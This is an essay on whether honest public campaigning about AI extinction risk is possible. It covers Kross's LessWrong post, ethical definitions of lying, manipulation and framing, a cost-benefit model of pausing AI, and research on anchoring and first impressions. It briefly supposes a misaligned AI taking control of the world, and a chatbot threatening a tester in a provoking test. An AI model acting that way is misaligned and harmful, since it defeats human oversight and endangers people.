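# Can honest mass outreach on extinction risk from AI work? First impressions, framing and party politics

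## The question and where it came from

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. People who fear it point out that several companies are trying to build machines smarter than any person, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a machine would have the goals its makers intended. A machine smarter than us with different goals might take control of the world to achieve them, and humans would be in the way. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, described two responses to this fear. One is to build a different machine that takes control first and does no harm with it. The other is to keep anyone from building such machines, at least while it remains unclear how dangerous they are, which Grace thought obvious enough to deserve at least a hearing. A laboratory can attempt the first on its own, but the second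 takes laws, treaties, or companies that feel they have no choice, which is why some people who fear extinction want the public to fear it too. Noah C. Wilson argues from history that societies have made their biggest changes, especially in the face of existential dangers, when public feeling shifted and forced institutions to respond, rather than through quiet talks among a few experts.

Mass outreach means communication aimed at the general public, rather than at experts, officials or people who already take an interest. Wilson includes plain information, storytelling, work with the media and attempts to change how the culture sees AI, and gives the goal as growing the AI safety movement. A campaigner with that goal may be tempted to mislead, since a frightening falsehood may recruit as many people as a frightening truth. Others think candour will work. *A case for courage, when speaking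 of AI danger* takes the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis, as a sign that the world is ready to discuss the matter openly, because much of the praise came from strangers and some from people who began as sceptics. That is some evidence, but people who agree to read and endorse a manuscript are not typical of the public.

### Shah's objection and Kross's proposal

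Nicholas Kross (2024) raised the question in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. He published it on 21 January 2024, copying most of it from an earlier comment of his own. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which is broader than extinction risk because it also covers a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of what happens. Kross doesn't define "principled", but he seems to mean outreach that persuades only by claims the speaker believes and by reasons the audience could examine and still accept.

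Kross was answering Rohin Shah, who describes himself as a research scientist on the technical AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and so has doubts about outreach while taking the subject seriously. In the passage Kross quotes, written more than a year earlier, Shah discussed attempts to slow or stop AGI by warning the public. The case for them, as far as he could see, was that campaigners might create "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs that implies that AGI is risky", that development would then slow down, and that the extra years would help. He did not like this case, and his overall guess was that such outreach does more harm than good. He added that on his own beliefs, which he granted not everyone shares, expecting wide outreach to produce something better than mass delusion was "assuming your way out of reality".

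Shah was talking about what the audience ends up believing, not quite accusing anyone of lying. A speaker can say nothing false and still leave listeners believing nonsense. Even after a careful explanation that a machine might pursue goals nobody meant to give it, some will go home thinking about robots with red eyes. Honest outreach should therefore meet two standards. The speaker should not deceive, and the listeners should not end up deceived, which is much harder to promise.

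Kross wrote that he agreed with Shah's forecast much more than with the verdict that outreach is harmful on balance. He accepted that most ways of frightening the public about AI would probably spread false beliefs. But he thought few people had tried one approach in a really public way. He called it "ignorance and asymmetry", though he suspected that somebody, perhaps the risk writer Nassim Taleb, already had a better name for it.

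According to the ignorance-and-asymmetry argument, the goal of the AI laboratories is a machine that can outthink people, and someone with no technical knowledge can reasonably find that scary. Even the smartest experts still disagree about it. Too much caution would cause an unnecessary slowdown, while too little would cause human extinction. A layperson can therefore reasonably call for it to be shut down until somebody figures out what is going on.

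Kross's message has one strength as a reply to Shah, which is that the listener has to get very little right. It doesn't explain how neural networks learn or why a machine might turn on its makers. The listener needs to believe only that the laboratories have this aim, that experts disagree about the danger, and that one of the two possible mistakes is far worse than the other. Someone who is very confused about the technology can still be right about all three. Although the argument is incomplete, since a halt has drawbacks of its own and "until somebody figures it out" sets no date, it isn't delusional.

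### The listener who does not vote

Kross wanted to reach politically disengaged Americans. Many eligible voters never vote, and even more vote only in presidential elections, or only in some of those. He wrote that he would bet a lot of money that few of them have a worked-out theory of why voting is pointless, of the kind he associates with the economist Bryan Caplan. He thought it more likely that they are busy or feel that one vote changes nothing. He also suspected that many know they are badly informed and stay home partly for that reason, content to leave politics to others, as they do everything else they don't understand. Kross cited no survey for this, but said he would like to see one that asked non-voters whether they are aware of knowing little about politics and whether this awareness keeps them from voting. Without such a survey, his description is a guess, and it covers only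 one country.

If the guess is right, the message suits the listener. Most campaigns begin by telling uninformed people to become informed, whereas Kross would tell them that they can reasonably ask for caution even if they are uninformed. But the same modesty could just as easily lead them to defer to experts. Someone who leaves elections to the people who understand elections may leave AI to the people who understand AI, many of whom work at the companies building it. The appeal to expert disagreement is therefore important, because the listener has to see that there is no settled expert opinion to defer to.

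Kross does not explain how convincing non-voters that AI might kill everyone would put pressure on anybody. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue weighs in people's attention and votes, as distinct from what they believe about it. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might kill everyone and then not think about it again. Politics of any kind tends to matter little to non-voters, and a government that worries about losing elections has little reason to worry about them. Perhaps this issue would finally get them to vote, but that is a lot more to hope for than their agreement.

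### First, and right the first time

In the second half of his post, Kross warned anyone thinking of trying this about the power of first impressions. Most persuasion, he wrote, works like broadcasting, with one speaker and many listeners. This is true online too, because when a video "goes viral", an algorithm has usually shown it to many people at once. He also cited anchoring, which in psychology is the effect of a first value on a later estimate, though he used the term loosely for the effect of any first impression on later opinion. He asked readers to think how many people take their whole view of a subject from the first segment they saw about it, whether by the comedian John Oliver or by a commentator on Fox News, the conservative television channel. He concluded that campaigners should be "very paranoid" about the first thing people hear, and that they must present the case for extinction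 risk correctly and before the other cases.

He thought this favoured his own message, because small errors would damage it less than they would a detailed story about how AI takes over. He suggested that the speaker finish by naming a detail or two that might be wrong and saying that the danger would remain, because the laboratories would still be working towards Earth's next intelligent species without strong safeguards. The point is fair, but a speaker who says in advance that his mistakes won't matter may make a careful listener suspicious, and the line will be honest only if the details he names really are minor.

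Kross wrote that there were still "a ton of ways to get this wrong", and he asked any media person who wanted to try it to wait for objections and answer them before starting. He disagreed with people in AI safety and in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the work on AI risk) who assumed that mass persuasion must either lead to the wrong actions or require manipulation. He wrote that even if they are right nine times in ten, the tenth is still worth aiming for.

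### Dexsin's reply

The only critic who commented on Kross's post was Rana Dexsin, who described the comment as mostly observation through "heavy fog of war" and partly speculation. Dexsin first quoted Kross's earlier description of what educated, left-leaning people online thought about AI. As far as Kross could gather, they thought that AI art is bad and that the real danger is capitalism. They also thought that talk of extinction was fake hype from the technology industry to help it achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and that the people talking about extinction kept company with racists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. This is one man's impression at one moment, and no count supports it. Dexsin asked why, if Kross believed it, his own warning about first impressions did not mean that he had already lost these people, since the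 first message they heard was not his.

Dexsin knew many people who fitted the description, and said that anyone who implied there was more to the technology, good or bad, than "mass stealing to create a class divide" immediately lost the argument with them. At best, the listener concluded that the flood of stolen and soulless work was about to get worse. The quieter ones worried that people were giving AI responsibility it was not ready for. Speakers who even hinted at machines smarter than humans lost them before they could explain that they were talking about the future. I think the quieter group is more interesting, though both groups come from one person's circle, because people who worry that AI is too stupid are less ready to hear that it may become too clever.

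Kross replied that he meant a different group, people who are not already very online with strong views about AI. They may use ChatGPT or an image generator for fun or work, or know AI only as another topic in the news. Dexsin conceded the point ("You're right, of course") and explained the mistake as losing track of the context, but left the comment up in case parts of it were still useful.

Dexsin had also considered an audience close to the one Kross intended, more ordinary and working-class people who use a little AI art without feeling strongly about it. Dexsin thought that even if a campaign began to succeed with them, they might confuse the extinction argument with complaints about art theft or biased software, which spread more easily. Some would then take up those complaints, some would reject the campaigners for sounding like the complainers, and some would keep quiet about their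 own use of AI. This worry does not depend on the misreading, and Kross did not respond to it.

The two also differed over "Dark Arts", LessWrong's name for persuasion that bypasses the listener's reason. Dexsin's intuition was that anyone who resorts to them should "go big or go home". Kross disagreed, and denied that his own message was an example. He argued that it is neither lying nor manipulation to tell people that an issue is complicated, that they understandably don't want to deal with it, and that they should favour the caution they practise in daily life. But he strongly agreed with Dexsin that people who care about the logic of a text tend to misjudge a truly mass audience, even when they are trying to correct for that error.

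### The pessimistic argument

Put these worries together and they make a case against the whole enterprise. Nobody in the exchange states it in full, and Kross rejects its conclusion, but it runs as follows:

1. The first message that people hear about extinction from AI fixes their opinion.
2. The first messages that many people heard were dismissive or politically coloured.
3. A message simple enough for a mass audience must mislead.

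So honest mass outreach fails.

There are two arguments here. If first messages fix opinion and many people have already heard a bad one, honest outreach comes too late for them, though it might still work on people who have heard nothing. If simple messages must mislead, honest outreach would have failed even with an audience that had never heard of AI. Kross accepts much of the first argument and responds to it by choosing a fresh audience. He answers the second by offering a simple message that he thinks is true.

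Psychologists can test whether a first message fixes opinion by giving people the same messages in different orders and checking, preferably some weeks later, which one stuck. A first impression that a second message can undo would be only a nuisance to campaigners. Pessimists tend to leave out that, if first impressions do last, an honest campaign that arrived first would benefit too. Experiments on individuals will not be enough to settle the question, because people online can see what others think before they make up their own minds.

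What people heard first, and how many of them heard it, is an empirical question about particular countries and years. Kross's sketch and Dexsin's acquaintances are reasons to investigate it, but not enough to settle it. That would take records of media coverage and repeated surveys of representative samples, broken down by party. The answer for Americans may not hold elsewhere, and it can go out of date, since people who knew AI only from the headlines in January 2024 have seen many more headlines since.

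Assessing the claim that a simple message must mislead is partly philosophical work. It requires a definition of "misleading", since every short message leaves things out and most are not lies. The rest of the work is again experimental. To answer Shah's objection, researchers would have to show people a short, truthful message and then ask what they now believe about AI, as well as whether they are more worried than before.

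## What makes mass persuasion honest

The claim that a simple message must mislead conflates several faults, some much easier to avoid than others. Lying is the easiest to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which you lie if you tell another person something you believe to be false and intend them to believe it. A campaigner who says that AI will kill everyone is therefore lying if they privately put the chance at one in four, but not if they sincerely believe it, whether or not it turns out to be true. Leaving something out is not a lie on this definition, since a lie needs a statement, though some writers prefer a wider definition that covers withholding information in order to deceive.

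You can also deceive people by telling them the truth. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Scott Alexander, 2017), an essay on how to change minds, mentions a larger-scale case, in which tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into the other causes of disease so that everyone would concentrate on those.

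Simplifying means leaving things out, which the tobacco companies also did. A reasonable test of whether a speaker has only simplified is whether listeners who later learn what was omitted would still have the same reason for the same conclusion. A sign saying that the ice is thin omits the thickness, the temperature and the physics of ice, and nobody who learns these things will feel cheated. A smoker will feel cheated on learning why the tobacco companies paid for all that research.

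Some short messages about AI pass this test and some fail it. "Companies are trying to build machines smarter than people, and they don't know how to control them" omits nearly everything about how the machines work, but learning those details doesn't remove the reason for concern. "AI will be the most powerful technology in history" is riskier on its own, because a listener may conclude that his own country should build it first. Hearing the omitted half, that the machine might turn on whoever builds it, would have changed his mind. Simple messages don't have to mislead, although listeners can still misunderstand an honest one, as Shah feared.

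### Manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, but a good argument does that too, so a definition needs some further condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most attempts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds problems with all of them. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, hardly anything qualifies except subliminal advertising as people imagine it. If any influence other than argument counts, dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Defining manipulation as trickery seems to leave out nagging, and defining it as pressure leaves out misdirection.

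Campaigners don't need a definition of manipulation if they know what to watch for, and some of the proposals help with that. The political theorist Keith Dowding would forbid persuaders in a democracy to appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves or to emotions they don't share. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent, because they use whatever influences people and disregard whether it shows them any reason to think or act differently. On his view, a campaigner would be manipulative if they tested twenty slogans and kept the one that frightened people most, without asking what it told them.

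Neither proposal rules out appeals to fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. A speaker who is afraid of AI, and has thought about whether the fear is warranted, may let the audience see that fear.

Framing, which means stressing one aspect of an issue so that the audience judges the issue by it, is a less clear case. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to phrase the risk one way or the other. The encyclopedia replies that a man on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. A campaigner has to mention either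 the chance of extinction or the chance of survival first, but can give both numbers in a few more words.

Even if a tactic is manipulative, it might be justified. Most philosophers would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This is a weak comparison for outreach on AI, though people who expect AI to kill everyone may think they are in the interrogator's position. The interrogator knows there is a bomb, whereas experts dispute the danger from AI, and the public, unlike the terrorist, did not create the threat. Many who accept the interrogator's conduct also think he should have used an honest method if he had one.

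### Symmetric weapons

Kross and Dexsin argued over "Dark Arts". According to LessWrong's *Dark Arts*, some people reserve the term for techniques that promote true and false beliefs equally well. Alexander calls these techniques symmetric weapons. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines an asymmetric weapon as one that is inherently more powerful in the hands of one side.

Documentaries are symmetric weapons. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man with cancer from asbestos whose life was saved by tobacco-funded research. Alexander assumes that if both hire good film-makers, the films will be equally convincing, whatever the facts are. People who rely on such weapons can only "win by coincidence". Logical debate is asymmetric because, at least in ideal conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence.

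Symmetric weapons can be honest, since the film about the smoker may be entirely true. Alexander would use them because the other side will, but he would not count on them in the long run. Debate, as he defines it, needs two people who have chosen to listen to each other, with no audience cheering them on. He admits that this doesn't scale, which is a problem for mass outreach. For the media, he suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on one piece together and publish only what both approve. Four researchers who had disagreed about whether correcting people's errors makes them cling to those errors did a joint study this way and found that it usually does not. A campaign could borrow the idea by giving its leaflet to an informed sceptic and cutting whatever the sceptic can show to be inaccurate.

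Kross's message uses a form of argument that can support false conclusions as well as true ones. Someone who refuses vaccines can say that the experts disagree, that skipping one injection does little harm, that poisoning a child would be terrible, and that caution therefore favours refusing. That argument fails because its premises are false, so the argument about AI can be better only if its premises are better.

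### What the ignorance argument needs

Of the premises that Kross states, the companies' aim is no secret and the disagreement among experts is easy to document. That leaves his claim that a needless delay would cost far less than extinction, and even this doesn't get a layperson all the way to asking for a delay. The argument also needs the premise that a delay would make extinction less likely, which Kross doesn't state, since a delay that left the danger as it was would be all cost. And it needs a rule that people who can't tell which experts are right should prefer the cheaper mistake, which is plausible only if the worse mistake isn't too unlikely. How unlikely is too unlikely depends on the other quantities, which is easier to see in symbols. Delay is worth it if

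p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the delay, r is the share of that chance which the delay removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the delay.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let p be 5%, r 10%, L the 8 billion people now alive, and C 6 million lives, lost because medical advances come later. The delay lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.5%. Half a percent of 8 billion is 40 million, so in expectation the delay saves 40 million lives and costs 6 million. It is worth it by a wide margin. Other made-up numbers, with L still at 8 billion, give other answers:

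| p | r | C | p × r × L | Is delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6 million | 40 million | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 6 million | 720 million | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | 6 million | 8 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 5% | 1% | 6 million | 4 million | No |
| 5% | 10% | 60 million | 40 million | No |
| 5% | −10% | 6 million | −40 million | No, it adds to the risk |

Kross's argument is strongest when the uncertainty is about p. With r and C as in the first row, delay is worth it whenever p is above 0.75%, so a listener who has no idea whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90% can still reach a conclusion. But delay stops being worth it if r falls below 1.5% or C rises above 40 million, and knowing that experts disagree about the danger doesn't help the listener estimate either.

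r can be negative, because a delay can make things worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its AI is at some level of ability. If nobody learns anything during the pause and the supply of computing power stays the same, the pause only adds to the time people are exposed to the danger. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory later passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which can lower the total exposure. In the paper's worked example, a pause in which nobody learns anything reduces risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. Even the benefit of moving faster is doubtful, because danger may rise steeply with speed. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on what people do with the time, and the phrase "until somebody figures out what is going on" expresses a hope about r.

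C is just as uncertain. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would soon have ended disease and ageing, delaying it by a year might lead to nearly that many deaths. If it would mostly have made office work quicker, the delay would lead to few or none. The length of the delay affects both r and C, so a listener can't judge a halt without some idea of how long it would last.

Formal models don't settle the matter either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner deciding for everyone would accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction from AI only if it were below 0.28%. To avoid even a chance of doom around 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. But that figure assumes the sacrifice would eliminate the risk completely, which nobody can offer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could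 easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Thoughtful people can therefore differ tenfold about how much risk is acceptable, even if they agree on all the facts about AI.

### Three objections

If the rule is to avoid the worse mistake, a listener can apply it to delay too, and may conclude that building a machine smarter than humans is the more cautious choice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary death, rather than to Russian roulette. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

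Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than it sounds. He warns at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it leaves out other important factors, and one of these is plainly the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. He would also pause briefly before fully deploying the system. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances, though at 58 he is among the living people whose interests it counts. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected others to quote the calculation loosely to support a vague feeling that speed is good, which would mislead by selective quotation. Still, the objection succeeds against any campaigner who presents delay as harmless. The usual reply, that a delay can end and extinction can't, is a strong reason to make L large, but it doesn't help those who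 die waiting.

Another worry is that tiny probabilities can be used to justify anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* feared that talk of AI risk triggers people's defences against such offers. People constantly hear from conspiracy theorists, salesmen and prophets that something deserves attention because the stakes are enormous, and they have sensibly learned to ignore it. Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, replied that almost nobody who has studied the matter thinks the probability is really small. Another commenter offered the AI researcher Quintin Pope as an exception, recalling that he put it at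 around 1%.

But 1% is much higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and people insure their houses against fires less likely than that. The difficulty returns once r is included, because a listener who thinks the chance is 1% and that a halt would remove a hundredth of it is being asked to act on one chance in ten thousand. Campaigners who say "even if the chance is tiny" therefore make their case sound weaker than it is, unless they believe the chance is tiny, and they would do better to explain what a halt would achieve.

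"Experts disagree" is also vague about how much they disagree. Tobacco companies could say it too, and some listeners will hear it as an even split. A speaker can instead say that some people who study the question put the chance of catastrophe near 1% and others above 90%. That is still short, and it is more alarming than the vague version. It leaves out how many people hold each view, and a careful speaker won't imply that the two groups are the same size.

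### Four hard cases

Suppose a campaigner fears extinction but talks about job losses because they are easier to discuss. Experiments can show whether this works, but not whether it is honest. Dowding's rule allows it if she really thinks job losses are bad. But some accounts define manipulation by hidden intentions, and her listeners will assume she has told them why she is there. I think her honesty depends mostly on what she asks for. She can argue from job losses if she thinks they alone would justify the policy, provided she admits her larger fear when somebody asks. But if she wants a worldwide halt and doesn't believe job losses would justify one, she is tricking her listeners by offering a reason she thinks is bad.

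Giving different reasons to two political camps is easier to defend. A speaker might tell conservatives that a few companies are gambling with everyone's families, and tell progressives that those companies answer to nobody. If he believes both, he is only choosing which to say first to each audience. He should be content for each audience to hear the other speech, since it probably will. But if he promises one camp that a halt will help their country defeat China and the other that it will end the rivalry, his promises conflict, and he wouldn't want either camp to hear both.

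Campaigners can honestly use a vivid but unrepresentative incident to show that something can happen, but not to suggest how often it does. Suppose a chatbot threatened a tester once in a thousand attempts, in a situation the tester had designed to provoke it. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but showing the transcript without mentioning the other 999 attempts invites the audience to believe that chatbots do this all the time. Adding "in a test designed to provoke it, and rarely" makes the story less dramatic, but it still shows that the behaviour is possible. The other side will have its own vivid case, perhaps a child saved by an AI-designed drug, so it is also in campaigners' own interest for audiences to ask how typical a story is.

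Stating more confidence than you have is the simplest case, because it is lying about your own mind. Ordinary speech allows some rounding, so someone who is 95% sure of rain may say that it will rain, but nobody rounds 25% up to certainty. The case can look hard because a speaker can be unsure of one thing and sure of another. Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 25% or 90% may be quite certain that it is too high, and can say so without hesitation.

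### The case for bluntness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that people who fear extinction from AI should say so loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. He wants them to be bold in what they say, without being arrogant or pretending that something is obvious when they don't think it is. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping us out, perhaps starting within three years.

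Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which was then vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for an attempt to capture a normal industry, because people who thought everyone was about to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. He says listeners can often tell when something is "fishy". He concedes that both explanations fit what happened, so the example doesn't favor either one.

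The reception of his book is better evidence, and he is frank about how he gathered it. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is an impressive share, but the sample is small. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, which would have helped timid speakers as well.

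Bluntness solves the problem of hidden motives, whatever its effect on politicians, because a speaker who has told you his worst fear has no larger one to conceal. But it suits some speakers better than others. One commenter who leans towards the 25% view said he could not honestly announce that the whole thing "should stop", because there are many ways of stopping and some would leave the world much worse off. He loosely compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists saying, with good reason, that the Shah's regime should end.

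Another commenter replied that people with such scruples often mislead in the opposite direction. They wish the race would stop but worry about a badly made halt, and outsiders come away thinking they prefer to continue with some safeguards. In trying not to overstate their case, they leave out their wish for the race to stop, which would surprise the listener most. The first commenter agreed that this was fair and an easy mistake to make, and said they would try to say more consistently that they wish people just wouldn't do it.

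## What a first impression does to one person's opinion

According to the pessimistic argument, the first message people hear about extinction from AI fixes their opinion, so an honest message won't do much good with the many listeners who have already made up their minds. Kross uses "anchoring" loosely for several effects that psychologists keep apart, including the pull of numbers on estimates, the advantage that the earlier of two arguments sometimes has, framing, and false beliefs that persist after correction. Some of these effects fade within days and some don't, so it matters which of them a campaigner faces.

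### Anchoring on a number

In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65, even though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

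Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to compare the strength of anchoring across very different questions. They had one group estimate each quantity without an anchor, and then took a low and a high value from that group's answers to use as anchors for other people. The usual measure is the anchoring index:

(median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

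The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman also asked students how long the Mississippi is. Those who first considered whether it was longer than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and those who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500, so the index is about 0.62.

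Suppose a pollster did the same with AI. Half of the respondents say whether the chance that AI kills everyone is more or less than 1%, and the other half whether it is more or less than 50%. Then everyone gives an exact figure. If the medians are 5% and 25%, the index is (25 − 5) / (50 − 1), or about 0.41. These numbers are made up, but the effect wouldn't be unusually large for a real experiment. By choosing which anchor to use, the pollster could truthfully report that the typical respondent puts the chance of extinction at either 5% or 25%.

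In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous reports asking more than 2,000 people, between January 1985 and May 1987, for the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He first asked some of them whether it was greater or less than 1%, asked others the same about 90% or 99%, and gave the rest no anchor. The low anchor lowered people's estimates and the high ones raised them. The effect didn't seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how worried they were.

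Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated well-known experiments on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. All four of the anchoring questions they included produced the effect in every sample. The two groups' averages differed by between 1.17 and 2.42 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that combines 2,601 measurements, puts the average at about 0.83, and the figure stays large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An earlier version of the review, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds that people who know more about a subject are harder to anchor. This probably doesn't contradict Plous, because someone can know the length of a river, but nobody knows the chance of a nuclear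 war, however much they have read about missiles. Extinction from AI is the same kind of question.

Some of the effect may be sensible. Klein and colleagues told some participants that more than 100 babies are born in the United States each day, and told others that fewer than 50,000 are. The average guesses were about 3,200 and 26,700. Someone with no idea of the answer could reasonably suppose that the experimenter had chosen a number near it. Plous also recounts an experiment in which estate agents toured a house with an official valuation of $135,000. Raising the listing price in their information packs by $30,000 raised their average valuation from about $114,000 to about $129,000. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their main considerations, so most did not acknowledge its influence, but a listing price is normally some evidence of what a house is worth.

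Uninformative numbers have less influence. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker effects, or none, from random numbers and from numbers that people merely happen to see. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that the effect of numbers people merely happen to see doesn't replicate at all, so reading "99% natural" on a yoghurt pot shouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Random numbers can still matter if people have to think about them in connection with the question. In Bahník's *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), 512 people in Prague compared the sizes of thirteen objects with numbers from an on-screen slot machine, and only afterwards estimated the sizes. The estimates differed by 234 metres on average between the lowest possible anchor, 1 metre, and the highest, 1,000 metres, even though twelve other questions came between each comparison and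 its estimate. The number that people had considered just before each estimate made hardly any difference.

A popular explanation of anchoring is that considering whether a number could be right makes you think of reasons why it might be, and those reasons come to mind more easily later. This would also explain why anchoring can last. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, one experiment found the effect undiminished after a week and another found it smaller. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) asked students whether they would buy things such as a keyboard or a dinner at a random price, and then the most they would pay. The effect of the random price shrank at first, then levelled off, and was still there after eight weeks. But Yoon and Fong also cite work in which anchoring did not last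 if people were distracted when they saw the anchor, and many people hear about AI while cooking or scrolling.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that measurements of how susceptible a person is to anchoring are unreliable (*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*). Campaigners therefore can't rely on them to tell who is easily anchored.

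So a first number can affect people's estimates for weeks, but that is far from fixing their opinion. The experiments measured what happens when nobody argues against the anchor, and Plous thinks the best remedy may be to come up with an equally extreme number on the other side. A speaker can supply both numbers by giving the whole range of expert estimates, whereas saying "even if the chance is only 1%" supplies only the low one. Plous pointed out a similar mistake by a newspaper columnist in 1986, who argued against missile defences by writing that one able to stop 99% of the Soviet arsenal might not be good enough. This left his readers with the idea that such defences are 99% effective.

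Plous stretches the word "anchor" to cover cases that needn't involve a number, such as a video mocking the idea of extinction, and cites an experiment in which essays for or against an arms control treaty shifted people's opinions of it. But essays contain reasons, and responding to reasons is neither surprising nor irrational. To find out whether the first set of reasons has an advantage over the second, researchers have to show people both.

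### The earlier argument and the later one

For *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read students a list of words describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The first group tended to imagine an able person with some faults, and the second a person whose faults got in the way of his abilities. About half of the first group thought he would be sociable, compared with about a quarter of the second, though most people in both groups thought him reliable. This is a primacy effect, in which earlier information counts for more. The groups were small, and hearing six words in a row is not much like hearing about AI over several years.

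Primacy effects of this kind are easy to disrupt. In *Experimental Attempts to Minimize the Impact of First Impressions*, Abraham Luchins (1957) gave people two paragraphs about a boy named Jim, who was outgoing in one and withdrawn in the other. When people read the paragraphs one after the other, the first had more influence on their opinion of Jim. When Luchins warned them against snap judgments, or gave them an unrelated task between the paragraphs, this effect shrank, and sometimes the second paragraph had more influence, which is called a recency effect.

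Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) explained when to expect each effect in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*. They took the transcript of a lawsuit over damages and rearranged it into a block for the plaintiff and a block for the defendant. Some people met the two blocks together and others a week apart, and some gave their verdict at once and others a week later. Miller and Campbell reasoned that people forget most of an argument quickly and the rest slowly, and that the first argument leaves slightly more behind in the long run. Suppose that either argument is worth 10 points when fresh. The first falls to 5 after a week and 4 after two weeks, while the second falls to 3 after a week. With these invented numbers, the four timings come out like this:

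| Gap between arguments | Delay before the verdict | First argument | Second argument | Which has more influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| None | One week | 5 | 3 | The first |
| One week | None | 5 | 10 | The second |
| One week | One week | 4 | 3 | The first, barely |

They found, roughly, that the first argument was more persuasive when people heard both together and gave their verdict later, and that the second was more persuasive when it came a week after the first and people gave their verdict immediately. The order made no clear difference in the other two cases. Later researchers have generally found the recency effect easier to reproduce than the primacy effect.

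Public debate about AI looks more like the third row of the table than the second. People usually hear the case for extinction risk and the case against it months apart, rather than in one sitting a week before anyone asks what they think. If someone asks them to sign something right after they hear the second case, the later speaker has the advantage, but most of that advantage will be gone by a vote held months later.

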